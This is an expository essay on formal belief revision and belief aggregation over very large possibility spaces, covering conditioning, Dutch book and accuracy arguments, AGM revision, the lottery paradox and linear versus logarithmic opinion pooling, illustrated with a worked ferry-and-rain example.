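# How AI systems should revise and combine beliefs over very large sets of possibilities

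## What it means to hold beliefs over a very large set of possibilities

Reasoning under uncertainty means holding beliefs about questions whose answers one does not know, revising those beliefs when evidence arrives, and combining them with the beliefs of others. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have each built formal accounts of how to do this. Most start from a list of the ways things could be, with belief spread over it. This is easy when the list has eight entries. Much of the difficulty arises because an AI system that answers questions about medicine, law and tomorrow's weather would need a list too long for any computer to write out.

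### Eight worlds

Someone in an island town wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow, whether the morning ferry will be late, and whether a meeting on the mainland will start late. Each question has two answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to answer all three. Each of the eight is a world, meaning a way things could be that settles every question under consideration. Together they make up the possibility space. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, a world in this sense fixes only the features that matter in the context, so it can leave open details such as the colour of the ferry captain's coat.

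An event is a set of worlds. Rain, for example, is the set of four worlds in which it rains. A proposition states that an event occurs, so we can do logic by comparing sets. "Rain and a late ferry" is true in the two worlds that belong to both events, and one proposition entails another when the second is true in every world where the first is true.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Here is how one reasoner distributes credence over the eight worlds, before and after hearing by phone from the harbour that the ferry is late.

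| Weather | Ferry | Meeting | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Late | Late | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Rain | Late | On time | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Rain | On time | Late | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rain | On time | On time | 0.14 | 0 |
| Dry | Late | Late | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Dry | Late | On time | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Dry | On time | Late | 0.06 | 0 |
| Dry | On time | On time | 0.42 | 0 |

The credence in an event is the sum of the credences in its worlds, so the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.40 in rain. Credences before a piece of evidence are called the prior, and credences after it are called the posterior. Revision is any rule for getting from the prior to the posterior. The table uses conditioning, which removes the worlds that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The four late-ferry worlds had a total credence of 0.36, so conditioning divides each of their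 credences by 0.36. Credence in rain rises to 0.67, even without direct evidence about the weather, and credence in a late meeting rises from 0.35 to 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an intuitive reason for dividing by the same number: if the evidence is true in two worlds, it does not by itself distinguish them, so the ratio between their credences should stay the same.

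People also believe things outright, without degrees. Suppose the reasoner accepts that it will rain, and that the ferry is late whenever it rains. The accepted propositions form a belief set, which is consistent if all of them are true in at least one world. Formal theories usually add every logical consequence of these propositions to the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) treats this idealisation as useful but unrealistic, since it assumes the believer is a perfect logician.

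The harbour then reports that the ferry is on time. If the reasoner adds this news and removes nothing, no world satisfies the resulting set of beliefs. The reasoner has to give up either the belief that it is raining or the rule about rain and ferries, and logic alone doesn't determine which, because the news is compatible with each taken alone. With a table of credences, conditioning on a punctual ferry lowers the credence in rain from 0.40 to 0.25. The prior settles the revision because it already assigns a credence to each combination of rain and ferry punctuality. This accounts for much of the appeal of credences and, as discussed later, many of their drawbacks.

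Aggregation is any rule that turns several reasoners' beliefs into one collective belief state. For credences it is usually called pooling, and the propositions on which the group needs a view are its agenda. Suppose the only proposition on the agenda is "it will rain", and one reasoner has credence 0.40 while a neighbour with a good barometer has 0.99. A plain average gives about 0.70. Another well-known rule, the logarithmic opinion pool, raises each person's credence in each world to some power, multiplies the results for each world, and rescales them to sum to 1. With both powers set to one half, this rule gives 0.89, almost 20 percentage points above the plain average. Pennock and Xia (2012), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, use the logarithmic pool to describe how trades move prices in a betting market.

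### How fast the list grows

Each additional yes/no question doubles the number of worlds, so n questions give 2^n worlds. Ten questions give 1,024 worlds and twenty give just over a million. Pennock and Xia use the example of the American college basketball tournament, a knockout with 64 teams. Each game eliminates one team, so it takes 63 games to find a champion, and those games have 2^63 possible outcomes, about 9.2 × 10^18.

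At eight bytes per credence, a table for the tournament would fill about 74 billion gigabytes. A machine that read a billion entries a second would need about 290 years to add them up once. Knowledge of the world would have to cover far more than 63 questions. With just 100, the table would have more than 10^30 entries, too many for any storage that anyone could build.

Replacing degrees of belief with all-or-nothing beliefs does not obviously solve the problem of scale. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought it helped. Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's book *Change in View*, reports his argument that a reasoner who means to revise by conditioning needs prior credences for an enormous number of conjunctions of the propositions it might want to update with the evidence it might receive, more than anyone could store. Harman concluded that explicit belief is mostly all-or-nothing. But checking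 all-or-nothing beliefs for consistency can also be infeasible. The psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, point out that for beliefs built from 100 simple propositions, this can, in the worst case, mean going through all 2^100 worlds, which would take more than 40 million billion years at a million worlds a second. Harman's own rules require much less than full consistency. Under them, people should avoid inconsistencies that are immediate or that they have recognised, which is feasible for a person.

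A system can store credences compactly when most questions bear directly on only a few others. In the ferry table, rain affects the meeting only through the ferry, so five numbers generate all eight entries: the credence in rain (0.40), in a late ferry given rain (0.60) and given dry weather (0.20), and in a late meeting given a late ferry (0.75) and given a punctual ferry (0.125). A Bayesian network is a diagram of such direct dependencies with a small table attached to each question. For a chain of 100 yes/no questions, each depending only on the one before, it takes 199 numbers instead of 2^100. The network is compact only if the dependencies are sparse, and getting answers from a compact network can still take a lot of computation.

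In practice, systems answer one question at a time. A language model has no stored table of worlds. It takes a question as text, computes a probability for it, and does a new computation for the next question. Kato (2026) points out in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that because the system evaluates each question separately, nothing forces its answers to related questions to come from a single spread of credence over worlds. With the eight-row table, the credences in "rain" and "no rain" sum to 1 automatically because both come from the same column, but without the table, someone has to enforce or check this.

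### Three ways for a space to be large

The tournament has a finite number of possible outcomes, but that number grows combinatorially with the number of games. Each outcome has a definite description, and the only obstacle to listing them all is the computation required.

Other spaces are infinite. The next big earthquake could strike on any of an endless series of future days, and tomorrow's exact temperature could take any value in a continuum. No amount of time is enough to check such possibilities one by one. A reasoner can't treat all the days alike either, because their credences must total 1, and an equal credence for each day would make the total exceed 1 if it were positive and equal 0 if it were zero. The reasoner has to favour some days over others, for instance by giving 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, and has to justify that choice.

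The remaining problem is that the reasoner may know only some of the possibilities, which can happen with a space of any size. Suppose the harbour calls to say that the ferry company has gone bankrupt and there is no ferry. None of the eight worlds includes this, so the news, taken literally, rules out every row of the table and leaves conditioning with nothing to rescale. The reasoner can add rows, but the rule for revising credences over a fixed list does not cover how much credence the new rows should get or which old rows should lose credence to make room. A scientist who meets a theory that nobody had thought of before faces the same problem.

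These difficulties can occur together. For example, infinitely many theories might explain the same data, and any scientist knows only a few of them.

### Three demands

A belief set should be consistent, and credences should be coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over worlds yields all of them. A reasoner with credence 0.7 in "the claim is supported" and 0.6 in "the claim is not supported" is incoherent, because the two must sum to 1, and a bettor could exploit the mismatch.

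Beliefs should also be computable in reasonable time. A problem is tractable if the time it takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Pennock and Xia note that the direct way of computing prices in their kind of market takes time polynomial in the number of outcomes. But a tournament is described by a list of games, and the number of outcomes doubles with each game. The direct method therefore takes time exponential in the number of games, which makes it impractical for tournaments with many games, the interesting cases.

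Beliefs should also match how often things turn out true. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true, and likewise at every other level. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined 85 experimental rain forecasts and found that they were poorly calibrated, since it rained only about half the time when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more.

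The same short article introduced the Brier score, now the standard score for such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between credence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones used here.) The score encourages honest forecasts, because if an event has chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q.

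Beliefs can be coherent without being calibrated. Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0 and no rain a probability of 1 every time would be coherent but wrong on three occasions, for a Brier score of 0.30. Conditioning on other evidence would never raise the probability of rain, because rescaling zero gives zero. Some Bayesians hold that coherence forbids absolute certainty about matters of fact, but a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.001 every time would meet that requirement and still be badly calibrated. Kato makes the general point that a system whose answers always fit together passes every test of coherence, however unrelated those answers are to the truth.

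A forecaster who gives rain its base rate of 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on exactly 30% of those occasions, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. They score 0.21, while the real forecasts in Brier's example, which varied from occasion to occasion, scored better, at about 0.095. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, ran a simulation of 10,000 forecasts in which a standard calibration check could not distinguish such a base-rate forecaster from an ideal one who used all the available information. They therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning that forecasts should be as concentrated as possible while staying calibrated.

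The base-rate forecaster is also coherent (0.3 and 0.7 sum to 1), and its forecasts take almost no computation. So all three demands are easy to meet with uninformative forecasts. They start to conflict when the beliefs also have to be informative, and when there are many related questions.

Calibration also does not guarantee coherence. In an example adapted from Kato, it rains on half of all days. A system always answers "will it rain?" correctly, with 0 or 1, and always answers "will it stay dry?" with 0.5. Both series of answers are calibrated, but each day's pair sums to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Kato proves that calibration on each question does guarantee coherence on average. In this example, the mean answers over many days are 0.5 and 0.5.

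### How systems should reason, and how they do

The subject raises two questions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. The normative question is how a system ought to hold and change its beliefs. The evidence on this question is mostly proof: axioms and their consequences, theorems showing that no rule can meet several attractive conditions at once, and methods with mathematical guarantees. A survey of actual reasoners could not refute such a theorem, but one can reject its premises.

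How systems actually reason is a descriptive question, so answering it requires observation. Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose that people test a description for consistency by imagining one possibility that fits it, and look for another only if the first fails. In one experiment, participants were right 97% of the time when the first possibility worked and 39% of the time when it did not. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested a commercial model built to return probabilities. They asked it both whether a label applied and whether it did not, in 480 such pairs, and the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. The records of forecasting systems and markets are also descriptive evidence, and they are the main way to learn about calibration outside the laboratory.

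Proofs about computation bear on both how reasoners do reason and how they ought to. They show what any bounded reasoner, one with limited computing time and memory, cannot do. They also affect which norms make sense, since nothing can follow a rule that calls for a sum over 2^100 worlds, and we then have to decide what to ask for instead. Harman found it hard to say whether his own theory of reasoning was normative or descriptive, because he thought the two kinds of theory were closely related. Feldman reads it as mainly normative, with rules written for reasoners who have human limits.

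## What axioms and betting arguments require of one reasoner

There are two classical accounts of how a single reasoner should hold and revise beliefs. In the first, the reasoner has credences, which must obey the laws of probability, and revises them by conditioning. In the second, the reasoner has a belief set, and any acceptable revision of it must satisfy a list of postulates. The arguments for the credence account are older, and the best known is about betting.

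### Losing in every world

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in a claim A and 0.5 in not-A. The gambling argument treats credences as prices. Someone with credence 0.6 in A should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if A is true, and should be willing to take either side of the deal. So a bettor sells this reasoner a ticket on A for 60 cents and a ticket on not-A for 50. Exactly one of them pays out. The bettor has taken in 1.10 euros, hands back 1 euro, and is 10 cents up whether or not A is true. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. (If the credences had summed to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead.)

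The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of credences is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent. Coherent credences are safe because a single probability distribution over worlds yields all of them. Under that distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout, so any combination of tickets has an average profit of zero and can't make a profit in every world.

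The size of the guaranteed profit measures how incoherent the credences are. Let pᵢ be the credence in claim i, and let wᵢ be 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The bettor stakes bᵢ on claim i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define it, is

max over b of [ min over w of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

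The cap on total stakes keeps the bettor from multiplying the profit by betting more. In the example, the best stakes are −½ on each claim, and the profit is 0.05 in both worlds.

The arbitrage profit is also the distance from p to the nearest coherent credences q, where distance means the largest gap between p and q on any claim. For example, the nearest coherent credences to 0.60 and 0.50 are 0.55 and 0.45, and both gaps are 0.05. To prove the result, start with the bettor's guaranteed payoff, which is the payoff in the worst world. This is also the lowest average payoff under any probability distribution over worlds, so we can replace the minimum over worlds with a minimum over coherent credences q, with qᵢ in place of wᵢ. The minimax theorem then lets us swap the maximum and the minimum. Once q is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the claim where q and p differ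 most, which earns that difference. Minimizing it over q gives the distance. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a proof along these lines and credits the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

It is less clear why a reasoner should care about being open to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several reasons not to. An incoherent reasoner can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bettor. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that incoherent prices also make a sure gain possible, if someone takes the losing side. The argument is therefore weak as a warning about losing money.

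The betting argument works better as a test for inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth 1 euro whatever happens, and the reasoner values them at 1.10. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) counts a reasoner as incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. The reasoner in the example would lose money whatever sentence A stands for. On Mahtani's reading, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds and doesn't depend on anyone actually betting.

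### Closer to the truth in every world

Another argument for coherence doesn't involve bets. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better in every world. If credences are already coherent, no others score better in every world. Here are the Brier scores for the example, averaged over the two claims.

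| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.2050 | 0.3050 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |

This follows from treating each world as a point, with coordinate 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these points, so they fill the solid shape whose corners are the worlds. Incoherent credences lie outside it, and moving them to the nearest point of the shape (the projection) brings them closer to every corner. The Brier score in a world is the squared distance to its corner divided by the number of claims, so this move lowers the score in every world.

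A reasoner that can't enforce all of the constraints still gains by enforcing some of them. Dragonevskiy shows that projecting its beliefs onto any larger closed convex set that still contains all the worlds lowers the Brier score in every world.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the argument. A reasoner with good evidence for a credence of 0.6 in A would do better to keep it and cut the other credence to 0.4, even though the new pair scores worse than the original if A is false. The theorem rules out the incoherent pair, but the reasoner needs evidence to choose which coherent pair should replace it.

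The argument also depends on how we measure accuracy. Predd and colleagues assume a proper score, which is one that rewards honest reporting, as Brier's does. With absolute error in place of squared error, the pair 0.60 and 0.50 has total errors of 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if A is false, and no coherent pair beats it in both cases. But absolute error is a bad score because it can reward misreporting. As Predd and colleagues show, someone with credence 0.6 can lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65. Their proof covers continuous proper scores that add up claim by claim, and Pruss (2021) extends the result to continuous proper scores that do not.

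### Changing credences over time

The arguments so far concern credences held at a single moment. Conditioning is the rule for changing them after learning E, and it sets the new credence in A to P(A and E)/P(E). In the earlier example, the credence in rain after news of a late ferry was 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for this rule. Suppose the reasoner plans to move to 0.50 instead. Before the harbour calls, the bettor sells it three tickets, all at prices the reasoner considers fair:

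- one that pays €100 if it rains and the ferry is late, for €24;
- one that pays €66.67 if the ferry is on time, for €42.67;
- one that pays €16.67 if the ferry is late, for €6.

The reasoner pays €72.67 in total. If the ferry is on time, the reasoner collects €66.67 and so loses €6. If the ferry is late, the reasoner collects €16.67 on the third ticket. Its credence in rain is now 0.50, so it considers €50 a fair price for the first ticket and sells it back to the bettor. This again brings in €66.67, for a loss of €6.

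This argument is weaker than the one for the probability axioms because the bettor has to know in advance that the reasoner will move to 0.50. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bettor cannot exploit a reasoner who has no plan and decides only when the phone rings. So the argument counts only against planning to violate conditioning. Mahtani leaves open whether there is any Dutch book argument for conditioning on the stricter reading of what such arguments show.

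Conditioning also has a consequence that is useful for testing reasoners. Suppose exactly one of E₁, …, Eₙ will turn out to be true, and the reasoner will learn which. Its expected future credence in A is

Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(A and Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ) = Σ P(A and Eᵢ) = P(A).

The expected future credence equals the present one, which is called the martingale property. A reasoner that expects its credence to rise on average should already have raised it. In the island example, the credence in rain has a 36% chance of rising to 0.67 and a 64% chance of falling to 0.25, for a weighted average of 0.40, its present value.

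The derivation assumes that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. Say the harbour has a problem today, and the reasoner gives credence 1/3 each to "rain only", "late ferry only" and "both". The harbour will report one true problem and won't mention any other. Whether the reasoner hears "rain" or "late ferry", conditioning on that problem raises its credence in "both" to 1/2. A bettor can buy a ticket on "both" from the reasoner today at 1/3 and sell it back tomorrow at 1/2, so in this case conditioning guarantees a loss. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues from cases like this that betting arguments can't support conditioning as a general rule. The reasoner can avoid the loss by conditioning on "the harbour reported rain" instead of "it is raining", because exactly one report will come in. But then it needs a prior over what people will choose to report, which further enlarges its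 possibility space.

Some violations of the martingale property are not mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from David Christensen, in which someone has just taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. His expected future credence that he can fly is high, but his present credence should stay low. The property is a fair test only of reasoners who expect to learn something without losing their faculties or memories.

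### Revising what one accepts outright

Conditioning divides by the prior credence in the evidence, so the ordinary rule is undefined when that credence is zero. A reasoner with outright beliefs needs a way to handle evidence it had ruled out. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985, known as the AGM model after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its eight postulates for revision, paraphrased below.

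| Postulate | What it requires of the revised belief set |
|---|---|
| Closure | It includes every logical consequence of its members. |
| Success | It includes the news. |
| Inclusion | It includes nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the news together. |
| Vacuity | If the news is compatible with the old beliefs, the reasoner drops none of them and simply adds the news. |
| Consistency | It is consistent, unless the news contradicts itself. |
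| Extensionality | Logically equivalent pieces of news lead to the same result. |
| Superexpansion | Revising by "p and q" gives nothing beyond what the reasoner would get by revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, then revising by "p and q" gives everything the reasoner would get by revising by p and then adding q. |

These constraints determine the form of the rule. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* sets out a theorem by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon for languages with finitely many basic propositions. A rule satisfies the postulates if and only if it is equivalent to the following procedure. The reasoner ranks all worlds by plausibility, allowing ties, with the worlds that fit its current beliefs first. When news arrives, it finds the most plausible worlds in which the news is true and believes whatever holds in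 all of them.

The islander accepts that it will rain and that rain makes the ferry late. The "At first" column below ranks the four worlds from most plausible (0) to least.

| World | At first | After "the ferry is on time" | After "sorry, it is late" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dry, on time | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dry, late | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rain, on time | 3 | 2 | 4 |

When the harbour reports that the ferry is on time, the most plausible world that fits the report is "dry, on time", so the islander gives up the belief in rain and keeps the rule about rain and ferries. If "rain, on time" had ranked above "dry, on time" in the first column, the islander would have kept the belief in rain and given up the rule. Both orderings satisfy all eight postulates.

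The postulates determine what the islander believes after the first call, but they hardly constrain the new ordering, on which the response to a second call depends. The islander could move "dry, late" ahead of "rain, late" for no reason. If the harbour then phoned to say that the ferry was late, the islander would conclude that the weather was dry, although nobody had mentioned the weather. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak for sequences of observations, and added four more. Under these, worlds where the news is true keep their order relative to each other, and so do worlds where it is false. If a world where the news is true was ahead of one where it is false, it stays ahead, and if the two were level, it doesn't fall behind.

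Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions (1988) record how much more plausible one world is than another, which an ordering does not. Each world gets a whole number, its degree of disbelief, with at least one world at 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its worlds, and the reasoner believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0. To revise, the reasoner shifts all the worlds where the news is true by the same amount, so that the lowest of them is at 0. It also shifts all the other worlds by a single amount, so that the lowest of them is at a number expressing how firmly it accepts the news. The table uses firmness 2 for both calls. After the correction, "rain, late" is back at 0 and the islander again expects rain. This method is close to conditioning, with subtraction in place of division. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern treat ranks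 and probabilities as special cases of a more general measure of plausibility, and show that AGM revision also amounts to conditioning on prior plausibilities.

Vacuity is perhaps the most contestable of the eight postulates. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* describes someone who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. She now thinks those two might both be French or both Italian, and still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, so Vacuity requires her to keep her belief about Satie and conclude that all three are French. But she has learned only that the three share a nationality, and it seems rational for her to doubt that Satie is French.

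### A large enough lottery

A reasoner might want credences for weighing risks and outright beliefs for everything it would like to treat as settled. The obvious way to connect the two is a threshold, such as believing outright anything with a credence of at least 0.99. This can work well enough when the space of possibilities is small.

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the reasoner has credence 0.999 that any given ticket will lose. For each ticket, it therefore accepts that the ticket will lose. It also accepts that one ticket will win, and these claims can't all be true. Raising the threshold only moves the problem to larger lotteries, because any threshold t below 1 leads to the same contradiction in a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. At 0.99 that means more than 100 tickets, and at 0.999999 more than a million.

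This is the lottery paradox. If no complete set of results for the basketball tournament has a credence above 0.01, a reasoner with a threshold of 0.99 will accept, of each set, that it won't happen. The reasoner's beliefs are then inconsistent even though its credences are coherent. The same problem arises in any large possibility space where credence is thinly spread.

One response is to keep the threshold and tolerate the inconsistency. Hannes Leitgeb has instead proposed a rule that guarantees consistency, and Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly have proposed another. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, state both rules in terms of a threshold t. Under Leitgeb's rule, the reasoner accepts a proposition only if its credence in that proposition would stay above t after learning anything compatible with what it accepts. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test because the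 reasoner's credence in it would drop to one half after learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Under Lin and Kelly's rule, the reasoner excludes a world if its credence in that world is less than (1 − t)/t times its credence in the most likely world, and accepts whatever is true in all the remaining worlds. In a fair lottery all worlds are equally likely, so the reasoner excludes none. Both rules avoid the paradox by having the reasoner accept nothing about individual tickets.

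They differ once the odds are uneven. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.70 that the ferry will be on time, 0.19 that it will be late and 0.11 that it will be cancelled, and t is 0.8. Under a simple threshold, the reasoner accepts "not cancelled" (0.89) and "not late" (0.81), but not their joint consequence "on time" (0.70). Under Leitgeb's rule, it accepts only what it is already certain of. Under Lin and Kelly's rule, it accepts "not cancelled". If it then learns that the ferry isn't on time, conditioning raises "late" to 0.63 and "cancelled" to 0.37, so under Lin and Kelly's rule it stops believing "not cancelled". This violates Vacuity, because the news was compatible with that belief. Yet dropping the belief seems right, since 0.37 is a lot of credence in a cancellation to ignore.

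Most of the earlier discussion used examples with three or four worlds. Douven and Rott studied larger spaces by drawing probability distributions uniformly at random and counting how often each rule allowed at least one belief with a credence below 1. These are their results for a threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | 3 worlds | 10 worlds | 1,000 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
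| Lin and Kelly | 0.39 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Leitgeb | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Under Leitgeb's rule, a reasoner with many worlds usually accepts only what is certain. Even the exceptions are slight. At 1,000 worlds, about 96% of them qualified because the single least likely world was improbable enough to exclude. Real credences aren't random draws, and evidence often concentrates them on a few worlds, so the 12% isn't an estimate for any actual reasoner. But the study does show that three-world examples are a poor guide to how these rules behave with many worlds.

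Lin and Kelly's rule also has a problem that its good figures don't show. Suppose one world has credence 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each. With t at 0.9, the cutoff is one ninth of 0.1, or about 0.011, so the reasoner excludes all 900 and accepts that the remaining world is the actual one, even though its credence is only 0.1. Douven and Rott met a related difficulty when they tried adding a minimum credence to the rule. At lower thresholds, the combined credence of the remaining worlds was usually too low to meet that minimum.

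Ranking functions also guarantee consistency, because a thousand worlds of rank 1 together still have rank 1. In a large space, though, many mildly implausible possibilities should together be more plausible than any one of them. Someone who uses ranks and finds each of 1,000 possible component failures mildly surprising would believe that nothing will fail as firmly as they believe that any given component won't.

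### Logic for free, and a prior from nowhere

Both accounts assume that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. For example, whether a particular 2,000-digit number has an even number of prime factors has the same answer in every world, so a coherent credence has to be 0 or 1. Someone who can't factor the number would sensibly say 0.5, but a bettor who has factored it could then make a certain profit. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes counting a loss as certain only if it occurs in every world the reasoner can't rule out. That makes 0.5 acceptable, but it leaves open which impossible worlds a reasoner may treat as possible while it is still calculating.

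The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading a logically closed belief set as what a person is committed to believing, which can be far more than the person has worked out. This reading preserves AGM as a standard for judging beliefs but helps less with building a system that has to revise them, especially since exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case.

The axioms also don't fix the starting probabilities, so even the forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0 is coherent. Belief sets have the same gap, because the result of a revision depends on a plausibility ordering. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain this ordering from users, data or experts.

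Reasoners with less extreme priors can disagree just as badly. The islander thinks a late ferry is more likely in rain (0.60) than in dry weather (0.20). Suppose a neighbour has the same credence of 0.40 in rain but reverses the other two numbers, perhaps because fine weather brings crowds that slow boarding. When both hear that the ferry is late, the islander's credence in rain rises to 0.67 and the neighbour's falls to 0.18. Both were coherent before the call and conditioned correctly on the same evidence, but they now disagree about how likely rain is, which they had agreed on before.

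## What theorems say about combining the beliefs of several reasoners

After the harbour's call, the islander has credence 0.67 in rain and the neighbour has 0.18. A town that wants one forecast could average these and get 0.42. Or it could average the credences they had in each world before the call, then condition the average on the news, and get 0.40. The axioms for a single reasoner don't determine which order to use. Theorems about groups cover many such conflicts, in which each requirement seems harmless but no sensible rule meets them all.

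### Averaging credences

Linear pooling sets the group's credence in each event A to a weighted average of its members' credences:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

The weights are the same for every event, are never negative and sum to 1. A weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so if every member's beliefs are coherent, the group's beliefs are too.

Kevin McConway (1981) and others showed that linear pooling is the only rule that meets both independence and consensus preservation, if the agenda contains every event and there are at least three worlds. Independence requires the group's credence in an event to depend only on the members' credences in that event. Consensus preservation requires the group to be certain of anything that all its members are certain of. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017), by the economist Franz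 Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List, recounts this result.

The proof for three worlds a, b and c starts from independence, which allows a separate formula for each event. If every member gives b zero credence, the group must too, so "a or b" gets the same group credence as a. Likewise, if every member gives a zero credence, "a or b" gets the same group credence as b. Since "a or b" has only one formula, a and b must share it, and by the same reasoning c shares it too. Coherence then requires this shared formula, D, to satisfy D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y list the members' credences in two different worlds. Only weighted sums satisfy this equation and always return a credence, and consensus preservation makes the weights total 1. With only two worlds, coherence requires only D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1, which many other rules satisfy.

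An agenda containing every event is unrealistic in a large space, because k logically independent propositions generate 2^(2^k) events, or more than four billion for k = 5. An expert panel may have views on a blizzard and on an interest-rate rise but none on "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". Dietrich and List therefore require only that the agenda contain the negation of each of its propositions. Linear pooling is still the only possible rule for most such agendas, given a stronger consensus condition: if every member's stated credences are consistent with certainty in a given event, even one outside the agenda, the group's credences must be too. The exceptions are agendas whose propositions form a chain, such as "the temperature will exceed 20 degrees", "25 degrees" and "30 degrees". For these agendas, an odd-sized group could take its median credence in each proposition and remain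 coherent.

Averaging people's probabilities can make two events dependent even when everyone agrees they are independent. Suppose two people agree that rain and an interest-rate rise are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.9, and so gives 0.81 to both happening. The other gives each 0.1, and so 0.01 to both. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for both, whereas independent events would have a joint probability of 0.25. Under the averaged probabilities, rain is evidence of a rate rise, which neither person believes.

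### Learning before or after pooling

Ana and Ben have credences over three worlds. The table also shows the result of each pooling rule with equal weights.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Ben | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Linear pool | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

Both then learn that World 3 is not actual. If they average their probabilities first and then condition, World 1 gets 0.400/0.650, or 0.615. If each conditions first, Ana gives World 1 a probability of 0.667 and Ben gives it 0.500, for an average of 0.583.

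The answers differ because Ana had credence 0.9 in what they learned and Ben only 0.4. Conditioning the average gives the same result as conditioning Ana and Ben separately and then averaging with weights proportional to 0.9 and 0.4, which gives more influence to the person who found the news less surprising. A group that accepts this change in weights can keep averaging and will get 0.615 in either order. The two orders conflict only if the weights should stay fixed, for example because they express the members' equal standing.

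Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies credences instead of adding them, avoids the conflict with fixed weights:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

Here s is a world, the weights again sum to 1, and c is the rescaling constant. For Ana and Ben, World 1 gets √(0.6 × 0.2) = 0.346 before rescaling, and the other two worlds get 0.245 each. Removing World 3 after combining their beliefs gives World 1 a probability of 0.346/(0.346 + 0.245) = 0.586. If Ana and Ben each rule out World 3 before their beliefs are combined, World 1 gets √(0.667 × 0.5) = 0.577 and World 2 gets √(0.333 × 0.5) = 0.408, so World 1's probability is again 0.577/(0.577 + 0.408) = 0.586.

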